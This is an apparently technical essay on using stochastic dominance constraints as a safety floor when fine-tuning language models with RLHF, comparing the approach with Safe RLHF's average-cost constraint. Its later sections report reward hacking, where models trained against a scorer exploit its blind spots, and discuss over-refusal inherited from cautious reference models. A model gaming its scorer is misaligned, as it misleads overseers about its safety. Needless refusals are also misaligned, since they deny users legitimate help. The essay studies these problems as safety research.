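# Stochastic dominance constraints as a safety floor for fine-tuning language models

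## Fine-tuning, average scores and the two orders of dominance

Stochastic dominance ranks uncertain outcomes by their whole probability distributions instead of by their averages. Economists developed it to identify when every decision-maker of a given kind, such as everyone who dislikes risk, would choose one gamble over another. *PySDTest* (Lee and Whang, 2023), a guide to software for dominance tests, traces the idea to two 1969 papers, by Hadar and Russell and by Hanoch and Levy. Operations researchers later used the ranking as a constraint, maximising an objective on the condition that the outcome dominates a fixed benchmark.

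The same constraint can apply to fine-tuning a language model. The benchmark is the model before fine-tuning, and the outcome is a score for the safety or helpfulness of its answers. The constraint allows fine-tuning to raise the scores, but not to improve the average while making bad answers worse. This requirement, called a safety floor, has a strict version, first-order dominance, and a weaker one, second-order dominance, which matches the preferences of risk-averse judges. The closest published experiments on language models use the strict version, so the two need separate definitions.

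### Fine-tuning from human feedback

Given a prompt x, a language model assigns each possible response y a probability π(y|x). Reinforcement learning researchers call π a policy. Fine-tuning adjusts these probabilities in a model already trained on a large body of text, and in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people's judgements guide the adjustment. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train the model to follow instructions by having it imitate good answers. They then collect human comparisons between responses to the same prompt and train a second network, the reward model, to predict which response people prefer. Finally, the language model answers a large set of prompts, the reward model gives each answer a score r(x, y), and an optimiser makes high-scoring answers more probable.

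The policy that enters the last step also stays on as a frozen copy, the reference model, written π₀ below. The training objective is the expected reward minus a charge for moving away from that copy:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The expectation is over prompts from the training set and responses that the policy generates. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the policy's own responses, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The coefficient β sets the strength of the KL penalty, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point and leaves the optimiser less freedom to increase reward.

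Developers want the divergence penalty because the reward model is only a proxy for what people value. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) describes the failure that the penalty guards against, in which the policy learns to exploit spurious patterns in the reward model and loses some of its command of ordinary language. The same paper notes that nobody can compute the divergence exactly for a language model, so training code estimates it from samples. It also notes that some researchers working on reasoning models have recently argued for dropping the penalty to save memory and let the model explore.

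A KL penalty is a poor safety floor, though it is sometimes mistaken for one. It measures how far the probabilities have moved from the reference model, regardless of how harmful the responses that became more likely are. Suppose a harmful response has probability 0.001 under the reference model and fine-tuning raises this to 0.01, while all other responses shrink in proportion. The KL divergence is about 0.014. With β at 0.1, the penalty for this tenfold rise is about 0.0014 units of reward, which a trivial gain elsewhere would offset.

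### Safe RLHF and the constraint on average cost

A single reward model has to score helpfulness and harmlessness together, but these often conflict. Refusing to answer a dangerous question is safer than answering it thoroughly, but less helpful. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated the two. Their annotators marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The team trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model C(x, y) on the harmlessness rankings. Because rankings determine only the differences between scores, the team also trained the cost model on the safe and unsafe labels, to push harmful answers above zero and safe ones below it.

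What they wanted was the highest expected reward subject to C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt and every response. Reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee something about every response a model could produce, so they settled for the average:

maximise E[r(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ −d

Here d is a margin that the developer chooses. To solve the problem they used a Lagrangian, an objective that absorbs the constraint with a weight called a multiplier:

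maximise over the policy, minimise over λ ≥ 0: E[r(x, y)] − λ · (E[C(x, y)] + d)

The multiplier λ sets how heavily training penalises average cost. Training alternates between improving the policy with λ fixed and updating λ by the rule ln λ ← ln λ + α · λ · (E[C] + d), where α is a step size and a moving average of recent costs approximates E[C]. λ rises when the average cost is above the threshold and falls when it is below, which leaves more room for helpfulness. Training also included a KL penalty with β = 0.1.

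Dai and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three successive rounds, with thresholds on the average cost of 0, −3 and −3. Human labellers judged 53.08% of the original model's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. That drop can't be attributed to the constraint alone, because the second and third rounds also added new attack prompts and fresh annotations. But the adaptive multiplier did seem to matter. The team also tried seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100, and in comparisons judged by GPT-4 none matched the combination of helpfulness and harmlessness reached with the adaptive multiplier.

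Safe RLHF has since become the usual starting point. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) starts from the same problem, with the KL term written into the objective. Two other successors handle the constraint differently, though both still control an average. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when a batch's mean cost exceeds the threshold. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that the original method gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its constraint, and adds a statistical guarantee.

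A model's average cost can fall even as its most harmful answers get worse. Suppose that before fine-tuning a model gives ten equally likely answers, nine with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 4, for an average of −0.5. After fine-tuning, nine answers cost −3 and one costs 12, for an average of −1.5. By the average, which Safe RLHF constrains, the model has become safer, and the multiplier would fall in response. But the nine harmless answers have only become slightly more harmless, while the cost of the harmful one has tripled. A stricter threshold of −1 makes the problem worse, because the new model passes and the old one fails. This happens because Safe RLHF applies a single multiplier to a single average, so a unit of cost removed from a harmless answer counts as much as a unit added to a dangerous one.

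Only experiments can show whether real fine-tuning behaves like this. The fall to 2.45% shows that harmful answers can become much rarer under an average constraint, but it doesn't measure how bad the remaining ones were. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) emphasize this limitation for uses where rare failures cause most of the harm, such as code generation, or open conversation in which a model might leak private data. They propose comparing the whole distribution of the fine-tuned model's costs with the reference model's.

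### First-order dominance

Three short lists of scores will serve for the definitions. Each model gives four equally likely answers, and higher scores are better.

- The reference model scores 0, 2, 4 and 6, with a mean of 3.
- Model A scores −2, 4, 5 and 8, with a mean of 3.75.
- Model B scores 1, 3, 3 and 6, with a mean of 3.25.

Write X for the score of a randomly chosen answer from the fine-tuned model and Y for the score of one from the reference model. The distribution function F_X(η) is the probability that X is at most η. X dominates Y in the first order if

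F_X(η) ≤ F_Y(η) for every number η.

Wherever one draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable scores, the fine-tuned model is no more likely to score at or below it. The same condition can be stated in quantiles. The quantile Q_X(p) is the value below which a fraction p of the distribution of X lies, and first-order dominance holds exactly when Q_X(p) ≥ Q_Y(p) for every p between 0 and 1. For two lists of equal length, this means sorting both from worst to best and checking that each value in X's list is at least as high as the value in the same position in Y's.

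Model A fails because its lowest score is −2 and the reference's is 0. Model B's two lowest scores are higher than the reference's (1 against 0 and 3 against 2), but it fails because its third-lowest score is 3 and the reference's is 4. The distribution functions show the same failure at η = 3, where three quarters of B's answers score 3 or less, compared with half of the reference's.

Lee and Whang give another equivalent condition using utility functions, which map a score to how much someone values it. X dominates Y in the first order exactly when E[u(X)] ≥ E[u(Y)] for every nondecreasing u, so everyone who prefers higher scores likes X at least as much as Y. If the distribution functions cross, some of these people will prefer X and others Y. Someone who cares only whether an answer scores at least 4 would reject model B, because half of the reference's answers do and only a quarter of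 B's do.

That objection to B is a little odd on safety grounds, because B's worst answers and mean score are both better. Its only shortcoming is a slightly lower score in the upper half of the list. First-order dominance rules out any loss, however large the gains below it.

### Second-order dominance

Second-order dominance is a weaker requirement than first-order dominance. It allows gains among the worst answers to offset losses among better ones, but gains among better answers can never offset losses among the worst. It can be stated in three equivalent ways.

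The most useful for computation uses the expected shortfall below a threshold, E[(η − X)₊], where (·)₊ means that negative values count as zero. An answer that clears the threshold η contributes nothing, and one that misses contributes the amount by which it misses. X dominates Y in the second order if

E[(η − X)₊] ≤ E[(η − Y)₊] for every η.

Ogryczak and Ruszczyński show in *Dual Stochastic Dominance and Related Mean-Risk Models* that this shortfall equals the area under the distribution function to the left of η, and many texts define the second order by comparing those areas. When η is very large, nearly every answer scores below it and the shortfall approaches η minus the mean, so a fine-tuned model that dominates the reference must have a mean at least as high as the reference's. If the reference never scores below some value m, its shortfall at m is zero, so the fine-tuned model may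 not score below m either, even once in a million answers.

Second-order dominance can also be stated in terms of utility functions, now only those that are nondecreasing and concave. Concavity means that each extra point is worth no more than the one before it, which is the standard description of risk aversion. X dominates Y in the second order exactly when E[u(X)] ≥ E[u(Y)] for every such u. The function −(η − x)₊ rises with slope one until x reaches η and is flat afterwards, so it is nondecreasing and concave. The condition on utility functions therefore implies that X's expected shortfall below any η is no larger than Y's. Conversely, on any bounded range of scores, every nondecreasing concave function is a constant plus a mixture of these shortfall functions with nonnegative weights. If X does at least as well as Y in expectation on each of them, it also does at least as well on the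 mixture. *Learning to Optimize with Stochastic Dominance Constraints* (Dai, Xue and colleagues, 2023), by a different group from the one behind Safe RLHF, builds a solver on this fact. In the Lagrangian of a dominance constraint, a whole utility function takes the place of the single number λ.

The last version uses conditional value at risk, or CVaR, the average outcome within a chosen worst fraction of cases. For scores, the worst cases lie in the lower tail, so

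CVaR_p(X) = (1/p) × the integral of Q_X(t) from t = 0 to t = p.

At p = 0.05, CVaR_p is the mean score of the worst 5% of answers, and at p = 1 it is the ordinary mean. X dominates Y in the second order exactly when CVaR_p(X) ≥ CVaR_p(Y) for every p in (0, 1]. *Beyond Expectations* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) describes the second order as a continuum of CVaR comparisons. The term "expected shortfall" has two meanings in this literature. Finance papers such as *A new characterization of second-order stochastic dominance* (2024) use it for CVaR, while Ogryczak and Ruszczyński use it for E[(η − X)₊], the average amount by which X falls below a fixed target η.

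Comparing shortfalls at every η is nevertheless equivalent to comparing tail averages at every p. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński prove that p times CVaR_p(X) is the maximum of pη − E[(η − X)₊] over η. If X has the smaller shortfall at every η, this expression is at least as large for X at every η, so its maximum, and hence CVaR_p, is also at least as large. A corresponding formula recovers the shortfalls from the tail averages, so the converse also holds.

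### Checking the two models

When each model's four scores are equally likely, its CVaR at level k/4 is the average of its k lowest scores. Both models' integrated quantile functions are linear between these levels, so comparing the averages at k = 1, 2, 3 and 4 is enough to check second-order dominance.

| | Lowest score | Lowest two | Lowest three | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference {0, 2, 4, 6} | 0 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
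| Model A {−2, 4, 5, 8} | −2 | 2 | 7 | 15 |
| Model B {1, 3, 3, 6} | 1 | 4 | 7 | 13 |

Every total for model B is above the reference's, so B dominates in the second order. Its third-lowest score is one point below the reference's, but its two lowest scores are together two points higher, so its total stays ahead. Model A matches or beats the reference in three of the four columns but falls below it in the first. Later gains can't make up for that, because the sums start from the worst answer.

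Comparing expected shortfalls leads to the same conclusions. At a threshold of 0, one of A's four answers falls short by 2, so A's expected shortfall is 0.5, while the reference's is 0. At thresholds 0, 2, 4 and 6, B's expected shortfalls are 0, 0.25, 1.25 and 2.75, and the reference's are 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 3. Checking these four thresholds is enough. Between neighboring reference scores, the reference's shortfall is a straight line and B's is convex, so if B's is no higher at both ends, it is no higher in between. Above 6, the reference's shortfall rises with slope one, the steepest slope possible, so B's cannot overtake it.

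### Why first order implies second, and why neither ranks everything

First-order dominance implies second-order dominance. If Q_X(p) ≥ Q_Y(p) at every p, then the integral of Q_X from 0 up to any level is at least as large as that of Q_Y. The utility definitions give the same result, because if X has at least as high an expected utility as Y under every nondecreasing function, it also does under every nondecreasing concave one. The converse is false. Model B is one counterexample, and another is a pair of normal distributions that Cen and colleagues use as an illustration, both with mean 0 and with variances of 1 and 2. The one with the smaller variance dominates in the second order, but neither dominates in the first order because their distribution functions cross at zero.

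Both relations are partial orders, so some pairs cannot be ranked. Model A does not dominate the reference in the second order, and the reference does not dominate model A because A has the higher mean. A and B are also incomparable because B has the better lower tail and A has the better mean. A policy that dominates all others may therefore not exist, so finding one is not a usable training objective. But every policy either dominates one fixed reference or does not, so this condition can determine which policies are allowed, and we can then choose among them by expected reward.

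Cen and colleagues object that the constraint gives no reason to choose between two allowed policies with the same expected reward, even when one dominates the other. They propose repeatedly replacing the benchmark with the latest improvement. This weakness seems tolerable in a floor, since its purpose is to rule out policies with a worse lower tail than the reference, and a tie between two acceptable policies does no harm.

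### Changing the signs for costs

Safe RLHF and its successors measure harm as a cost, where lower is better, and the definitions above are for scores. The safe way to convert is to set the score equal to minus the cost and leave everything else alone. Written out for the costs C of the fine-tuned model and C₀ of the reference model, the conditions become:

- first order: Q_C(p) ≤ Q_C₀(p) for every p;
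- second order: E[(C − η)₊] ≤ E[(C₀ − η)₊] for every η.

The second line compares the expected excess of cost above each threshold. Equivalently, for every fraction p, the average cost of the worst p of answers, now in the upper tail, must be no higher than the average for the reference's worst p.

For first-order dominance, the conversion only requires swapping the two models. Chittepu and colleagues write their target as the reference's cost distribution dominating the learned policy's, so the dominating model is the worse one. They also weight the quantiles unequally, which connects their method to spectral risk measures, a family of tail-sensitive averages. For second-order dominance, a swap alone gives the wrong test, because it compares the lower tail of the costs, where the harmless answers are. Suppose the reference costs are 0, 2, 4 and 6 and the new costs are −5, 2, 4 and 9. The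 reference's partial sums from the bottom are 0, 2, 6 and 12, and the new model's are −5, −3, 1 and 10. The reference's sums are all higher, so the new model passes the swapped test even though the worst cost has risen from 6 to 9. Summing from the top compares the worst costs first, so the new model correctly fails.

This mistake is easy to make because papers define second-order dominance differently. *Law-Invariant Return and Star-Shaped Risk Measures* (2023) uses increasing convex functions, which suit losses, whereas Lee and Whang use increasing concave ones, which suit gains. *Stochastic dominance of sums of risks under dependence conditions* (2025) calls the concave version the increasing concave order and the convex version the increasing convex or "stop-loss" order, and relates the two by replacing each variable with its negative.

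## What the floor requires: choosing the score, the reference and the prompts

To write the safety floor as an optimisation problem, a developer needs a collection of prompts D, a reference model and a safety score s(x, y) that is higher for safer answers. With a cost model, s is simply minus the cost. For any policy π, let S(π) be the score of a random answer: draw a prompt from D, let the policy answer it, and score the answer. The second-order problem is then

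maximise over π: E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

subject to E[(η − S(π))₊] ≤ E[(η − S(π₀))₊] for every η.

The objective is the usual one from RLHF, where r measures helpfulness. This problem has one constraint for each threshold η, whereas Safe RLHF has a single constraint on the average cost. The first-order problem has the same objective but the stricter constraint P(S(π) ≤ η) ≤ P(S(π₀) ≤ η) for every η.

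The reference model always meets its own floor, so at least one policy is always allowed. A fixed threshold on average cost does not guarantee this, because a developer may pick a threshold that no policy can reach. Chittepu and colleagues come closest to this formulation in published work on language models, but they use the first-order comparison, pool the costs of all prompts and train with a relaxed version of the constraint.

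### Floors on safety, on helpfulness, or on both

A safety floor doesn't stop a model from refusing everything; only the helpfulness reward and the KL penalty discourage that. In *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024) note that if usefulness doesn't matter, a policy can easily meet a safety constraint by refusing to answer. They also describe "exaggerated safety behaviors" in Safe RLHF, meaning harmless but unhelpful answers.

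Exchanging the two scores gives a floor on helpfulness. The developer then maximises average safety while requiring the helpfulness distribution to dominate the reference's. This suits a model that is already useful but needs more safety training, because refusals of ordinary requests score badly on helpfulness and the constraint limits them. Helpfulness can also be both the objective and the constrained score, so that training can't raise the average by making the worst answers worse.

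A developer who wants both floors adds both sets of constraints. Wachi and colleagues extend their average-based formulation to several safety functions this way, and *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives each safety property its own constraint and multiplier. However, separate floors don't control how the two scores combine in each answer. Suppose half of the reference's answers are safe but unhelpful, and the other half are helpful but unsafe. Half of a new model's answers could be safe and helpful, and the other half unsafe and unhelpful. Each score has the same distribution as before, so the new model meets both floors even though half of its answers are now both unsafe and unhelpful.

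### A weak reference gives a weak floor

The floor requires the new model to be no worse than the reference, which is reassuring only if the reference is good. Chittepu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, as the reference after supervised fine-tuning on general instructions. Their cost model classified 55% of its answers to the test prompts as safe. A model that gave unsafe answers 45% of the time could therefore meet this floor, provided its costs were no higher. In the same experiments, Safe RLHF reached 93% safe answers and the dominance-trained models reached 88% to 97%, all far above what the floor alone required. Chittepu and colleagues had also required a minimum improvement over the reference, which probably explains much of the gain.

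Developers can choose the reference from three stages of a model's training. A raw pretrained model is the weakest choice. It continues text and may not answer the question, so a scorer trained on assistants' answers has little basis for judging its output. Its worst outputs are also likely to score so badly that almost any fine-tuned model would satisfy the constraint at the low thresholds, which matter most for safety.

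A supervised fine-tuned model at least answers in the right format. It is the usual reference partly because RLHF already keeps a copy of it for the KL penalty. But imitating good answers to general instructions teaches a model little about refusing dangerous requests. Alpaca-7B, the supervised fine-tuned model that Safe RLHF started from, gave harmful answers more than half the time.

An already aligned model sets a much higher floor. It is the natural reference for adapting a released assistant to a new task while keeping its safety training. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) studies this setting and notes that fine-tuning can damage safety even when the new data are benign. Still, aligned models aren't uniformly safe. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before further training, had an attack success rate of 28.7% on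 HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. A floor set by that model on those prompts would allow failures on more than a quarter of them.

The floor and the KL penalty can use different reference models. A developer could start from a supervised fine-tuned model, keep the penalty relative to it, and take the floor from a safer assistant. The starting policy would then violate the constraint, and a policy that satisfies it would be guaranteed to exist only if the model in training could match the safer assistant.

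Developers who fine-tune repeatedly can use the latest accepted model as the next reference. Dominance is transitive, so if each model dominates the one before it, the last dominates the first. But if each round allows the expected shortfall to rise by 0.01, it may rise by 0.1 over ten rounds.

### References that refuse too much

Safer references often refuse more. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) found that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was the safest model it tested and also the one that refused harmless requests most often. Safety scorers tend to rate refusals highly, sometimes for poor reasons. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) describes a "refusal-cue shortcut" in guard models, the classifiers that label answers safe or unsafe. If the reference refuses often and the scorer gives refusals top marks, those refusals become part of the safety standard set by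 the floor.

How much this restricts the new model depends on the order of dominance. Let 5 be the highest possible safety score, and let the reference refuse 60% of requests, scoring 5 each time, and score 1 on the rest. A first-order floor requires at least 60% of the new model's answers to score 5. If only refusals score that high, the new model must refuse at least as often as the reference. A second-order floor would allow a model that scores 3.5 on every answer, because its average is 3.5 against the reference's 3.4 and its worst answers are much better. The new model can therefore replace refusals with careful answers as long as it also improves the bad ones. But if the reference scores 5 on everything, the new model must too, even under a second-order floor. Experiments are needed to measure how much inherited refusals reduce helpfulness.

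### Pooling prompts can hide a regression

The distribution of S(π) pools scores across prompts and sampled answers, so comparing two of these distributions ignores which prompt produced which score. Suppose two prompts are equally likely, one asking how to make a poison and the other asking for an insulting limerick, and a safe answer scores 1 while an unsafe one scores 0. The reference model is always safe on the poison prompt and always unsafe on the limerick prompt, and fine-tuning reverses this. Both models' distributions put half their probability on 0 and half on 1, so the fine-tuned model meets the first-order and second-order floors exactly, even though it is more dangerous.

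The pooled second-order constraint allows this because it is an average over prompts. Write S(π, x) for the score of a random answer to prompt x, and let

G(x, η) = E[(η − S(π, x))₊] − E[(η − S(π₀, x))₊]

be the amount by which fine-tuning increases the expected shortfall on that prompt. The pooled floor requires the average of G(x, η) over x to be at most zero for every η. A gain on one prompt can offset a loss on another, provided both affect the shortfall at the same thresholds.

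This is a narrower loophole than the one in an average-cost constraint. There, very safe answers can make up for unsafe ones, which *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls "safety compensation". Under a pooled second-order floor, making a safe answer even safer can't offset a new unsafe one, because it doesn't reduce the shortfall at low thresholds. Making an unsafe answer less unsafe can reduce that shortfall, so it can still offset a new unsafe answer.

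Peng and colleagues also showed that compensation affects training. They began with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Training with the average constraint did not make it safer. They then replaced the average cost in the Lagrangian with the average of max(0, C), so that safe answers could no longer offset unsafe ones, and the number of unsafe answers fell.

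Their penalty is the expected amount by which cost exceeds a single threshold, zero, and they aim to bring that penalty to zero. Pooling prompts can't hide a failure if they succeed, because an average of nonnegative numbers is zero only if every number is zero. Pooling also can't hide an answer that scores below the reference's overall minimum, because a dominance floor rules out such answers on every prompt. It can hide regressions only where the reference already has failures, since fixing those on some prompts can offset new failures on others.

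### A floor for each prompt or each harm category

The obvious fix is to require G(x, η) ≤ 0 for every prompt separately. This rules out trading off poison prompts against limerick prompts, and it implies the pooled floor, since an average of nonpositive numbers is nonpositive. But it is so strict that a model would fail if it became much safer on 9,999 prompts and slightly worse on one. It also requires enough answers to each prompt to estimate a whole distribution, whereas RLHF training often draws only a few. Chittepu and colleagues drew two. Checking every prompt in D still gives no guarantee for prompts outside D.

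Grouping prompts by type of harm is a compromise. A developer could, for example, impose a separate floor on the prompts in each of Safe RLHF's 14 harm categories. Improvements on insults could then no longer offset losses on weapons, because the scores would enter different constraints. Trades within a category would remain possible, so choosing the categories means judging which harms may offset one another. A category that covers both pepper spray and nerve agents would be too broad, but very narrow categories contain few prompts and run into the same shortage of data as single prompts.

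Another option is to measure the change on each example and limit how often it is large, as Entesari and Fazlyab do. Such a constraint on paired differences would detect the swap, but it would no longer compare two score distributions.

The mix of prompts matters under all of these schemes. If D contains only ordinary requests, nearly every answer is safe and the floor hardly restricts anything. Lee and colleagues trained on 40% harmful prompts, 30% borderline ones and 30% general instructions. Dai and colleagues changed their mixture between rounds of Safe RLHF. A developer who changes the mixture has to score the reference again on the new prompts, because otherwise the difference between the two models' scores would mostly reflect the difference in prompts.

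### Preference-trained scores have no common zero

Pooling causes a further problem when the score comes from human rankings. Reward and cost models usually follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer answer y to answer y′ is

σ(s(x, y) − s(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

This formula depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged, so the rankings contain no information about a constant added to all of a prompt's scores. The trained network's scores include some such constant for each prompt, but nothing in the data makes a score of 3 on one prompt comparable with a score of 3 on another.

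The constants cancel when a constraint compares a model's average with a reference model's, because both models answer the same prompts equally often and each constant adds the same amount to both averages. Huang and colleagues give this as a reason for requiring a margin over a reference model's average safety instead of a fixed threshold, which the constants do affect. Dominance lacks this advantage, even though it also compares two models on the same prompts.

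On two prompts, the reference could score 0 on the first and 1 on the second, while the new model scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, with each model always giving the same answer to a given prompt.

| Constant added | Reference scores | New model's scores | Difference in averages | Second-order comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 | Identical distributions |
| 10 on prompt 2 | 0, 11 | 1, 10 | 0 | New model dominates |
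| 10 on prompt 1 | 10, 1 | 11, 0 | 0 | Reference dominates |

In the middle row the new model's lower score is 1 and the reference's is 0, and both totals are 11. In the last row the lower scores are swapped. The answers and the predicted human preferences are the same in all three rows, but the new model passes in the first two and fails in the third. The result changes because a large constant added to one prompt's scores moves its answers out of the lower tail, so the worst score comes from the other prompt. First-order dominance is no safer here, because the two models tie in the first row and neither dominates in the others.

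Real scorers do use different scales for different prompts. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) tested Skywork-Reward-V2, an open reward model, on sentence-completion prompts that differed only in a short phrase, and found that each phrase led to a different reward scale. It corrected for this by subtracting the pretrained model's average reward on the prompt and dividing by the standard deviation. In the two-prompt case, subtracting the reference's average is enough. Whatever constants were added, the reference then scores 0 and 0 and the new model scores 1 and −1, so the new model fails the floor. Setting a separate floor for each prompt also removes the problem, because a constant added to a prompt's scores shifts both distributions by the same amount.

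### What safe and unsafe labels add

The safe and unsafe labels in Safe RLHF's cost model are a partial solution. Dai and colleagues added the term −log σ(z · C(x, y)) to the training loss, where z is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one. They interpret this term as a comparison with an imaginary answer that lies on the boundary between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero for every prompt.

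This penalises arbitrary constants. If a harmless answer has a cost of −2, its label term is about 0.13. Adding 10 to every cost on that prompt leaves the ranking loss unchanged but raises the label term to about 8. When a prompt has both harmful and harmless answers in the data, the labels keep its zero point roughly in place by penalising shifts in either direction. When all of its labelled answers are harmless, the costs can drift downwards, because lower costs reduce the loss further. The learned zero point is also noisy. The cost model put 95.62% of test answers on the correct side of zero in the first round, but only about 85% in the next two.

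Labels set the zero point of the cost score but don't make it a measure of harm. In the Bradley–Terry model, a cost gap of 2 between two answers means that people rank one as more harmful with odds of about 7.4 to 1. People might agree equally strongly that a rude answer is worse than a polite one and that instructions for a bomb are worse than a rude answer, which would make the two gaps equal. The gap measures agreement about the order, but expected shortfall treats it as an amount of harm.

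Chittepu and colleagues say they trained their cost model with the standard Bradley–Terry loss, but also that they followed Safe RLHF's modelling procedure, which adds a label term. If they left that term out, arbitrary constants could have affected their pooled comparison.

### Rescaling the scores

Even with a common zero, the spacing of the scores affects second-order dominance. First-order dominance depends only on their ranking. If g is any strictly increasing function, S is at most η exactly when g(S) is at most g(η), so applying g to every score leaves all first-order comparisons unchanged. This requires the same g for all prompts, which is why the constants in the previous example could still change first-order comparisons.

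Second-order dominance depends on the total amount by which answers fall short, so stretching part of the scale can change the result. Model B from the earlier example scored 1, 3, 3 and 6 and dominated a reference that scored 0, 2, 4 and 6. Squaring these scores keeps their order and gives 1, 9, 9 and 36 for B and 0, 4, 16 and 36 for the reference. The three lowest squared scores total 19 for B and 20 for the reference, so B no longer dominates, because squaring magnified the loss from 4 to 3 more than the gains lower down. Second-order dominance is never lost by adding a constant to all scores, multiplying them by a positive number, or applying an increasing concave function such as the square root, though a concave function can create dominance that wasn't there before.

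A classifier can report either the probability that an answer is safe or the logarithm of the odds. Both scores rank answers in the same order, but they space them differently. Probabilities of 0.01 and 0.000001 are almost equal, while their log-odds are about −4.6 and −13.8, so on the log-odds scale the worse answer adds far more to the shortfall. A developer who uses a second-order floor therefore has to decide which differences should count as large. A first-order floor avoids this decision because it doesn't allow gains to offset losses.

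Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, offer a way to remove the units altogether. They replace each score with the answer's rank R, the share of the reference model's answers to the same prompt that it beats, counting ties as half. No increasing rescaling changes these ranks, even if it differs between prompts. Without ties, the reference's own ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the prompt or the scorer. Its expected shortfall at η is therefore η²/2, and a second-order floor on ranks becomes

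E[(η − R)₊] ≤ η²/2 for every η between 0 and 1.

At η = 1, this requires the new model to beat the reference at least half the time. In the two-prompt case, every comparison of the reference with itself is a tie, so the reference's ranks are both 0.5. The new model's ranks are 1 and 0, so it fails under any choice of constants.

Balashankar and colleagues used ranks to train models but did not impose a floor. With 100 reference answers per prompt, ranks gave a better balance between win rate and divergence from the reference than several alternatives, on both helpfulness and harmlessness data. Ranks have a serious weakness as safety scores because they don't measure severity. The worst answer ranks near 0 even when all the reference's answers are harmless, and the least dangerous ranks near 1 even when all are dangerous. An answer worse than anything in the reference sample has rank 0 however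 harmful it is, so any tolerance for sampling error lets some such answers through. Pooling ranks across prompts also lets better answers to one prompt offset worse answers to another, so a model could meet the floor while always landing in the upper half on the first and the lower half on the second.

### When training exploits the scorer

A dominance constraint applies to scores, so it accounts for harm only where the scores reflect it. Fine-tuning pushes the model toward answers that score well, including answers that score well by mistake. Recent experiments show how this happens with both safety and helpfulness scores.

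Lee and colleagues tested Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that an answer is harmful. On human-labelled answers, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful ones as safe and never confidently flagged a harmless one. All its confident errors were therefore ones that training could exploit. The team then used one minus the probability of harm as a reward on harmful prompts. The amount of harm that Jev confidently missed fell in all 11 runs, as measured by a separate guard model. Other harm mostly fell faster, so Jev confidently missed a larger share of what remained. When the team rounded the probability to 0 or 1 before using it as the reward, the amount of missed harm rose in both runs.

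Training against this imperfect scorer, with a helpfulness term added on ordinary prompts, still cut the attack success rate on HarmBench from 28.7% to at most 3.3%, according to the benchmark's own classifier. But a floor would be most wrong about the remaining failures, because any answer that Jev confidently passes scores near the top of the scale. Replacing detected harm with undetected harm would therefore look like an improvement at every threshold.

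Quality scores can fail more badly. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on scores from a judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria, and compared its decisions with those of three stronger judges. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of newly credited medical criteria that all three stronger judges rejected grew from 39% to 65%. The training score kept rising while the stronger judges' score levelled off. A better training judge kept the share between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend. Even then, judges shown no criteria preferred the original model on 78.4% of prompts, as *Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes in reviewing this work. The criteria rewarded completeness and included too little on accuracy and relevance. A model could have met a helpfulness floor on that score while most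 of its answers got worse.

How much protection is left depends on the size of the errors. Let T be the true safety score and S the measured one. If the new model meets a second-order floor on S, then at every threshold its true expected shortfall exceeds the reference's by at most

E[(S − T)₊] for the new model + E[(T − S)₊] for the reference.

The first term is the average amount by which the scorer overrates the new model, and the second is the average amount by which it underrates the reference. This follows because lowering an answer's score raises its shortfall by at most the same amount. If both terms are small, the floor on measured scores is close to a floor on true ones. But optimisation tends to increase the first term, so the scorer's accuracy on the reference model's answers before training is a poor predictor of how large that term will become.

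Suppose the reference gives 10 harmful answers in 100, and the scorer correctly assigns them 0 and all the others 1. The new model gives 15 harmful answers in 100, but 13 have a style that the scorer mistakes for safe. Only two answers score 0, so the new model dominates the reference even in the first order, although it gives harmful answers 50% more often. The scorer overrates the new model's answers by 0.13 on average. Adding this to the measured shortfall of 0.02 at η = 1 gives the true shortfall of 0.15.

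Developers can look for such errors by repeating the comparison with a scorer that wasn't used in training. Every 20 training steps, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores the same answers with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. If the first score rises while the second falls, a constant bias in either judge can't be the cause, and the model is probably exploiting the training judge.

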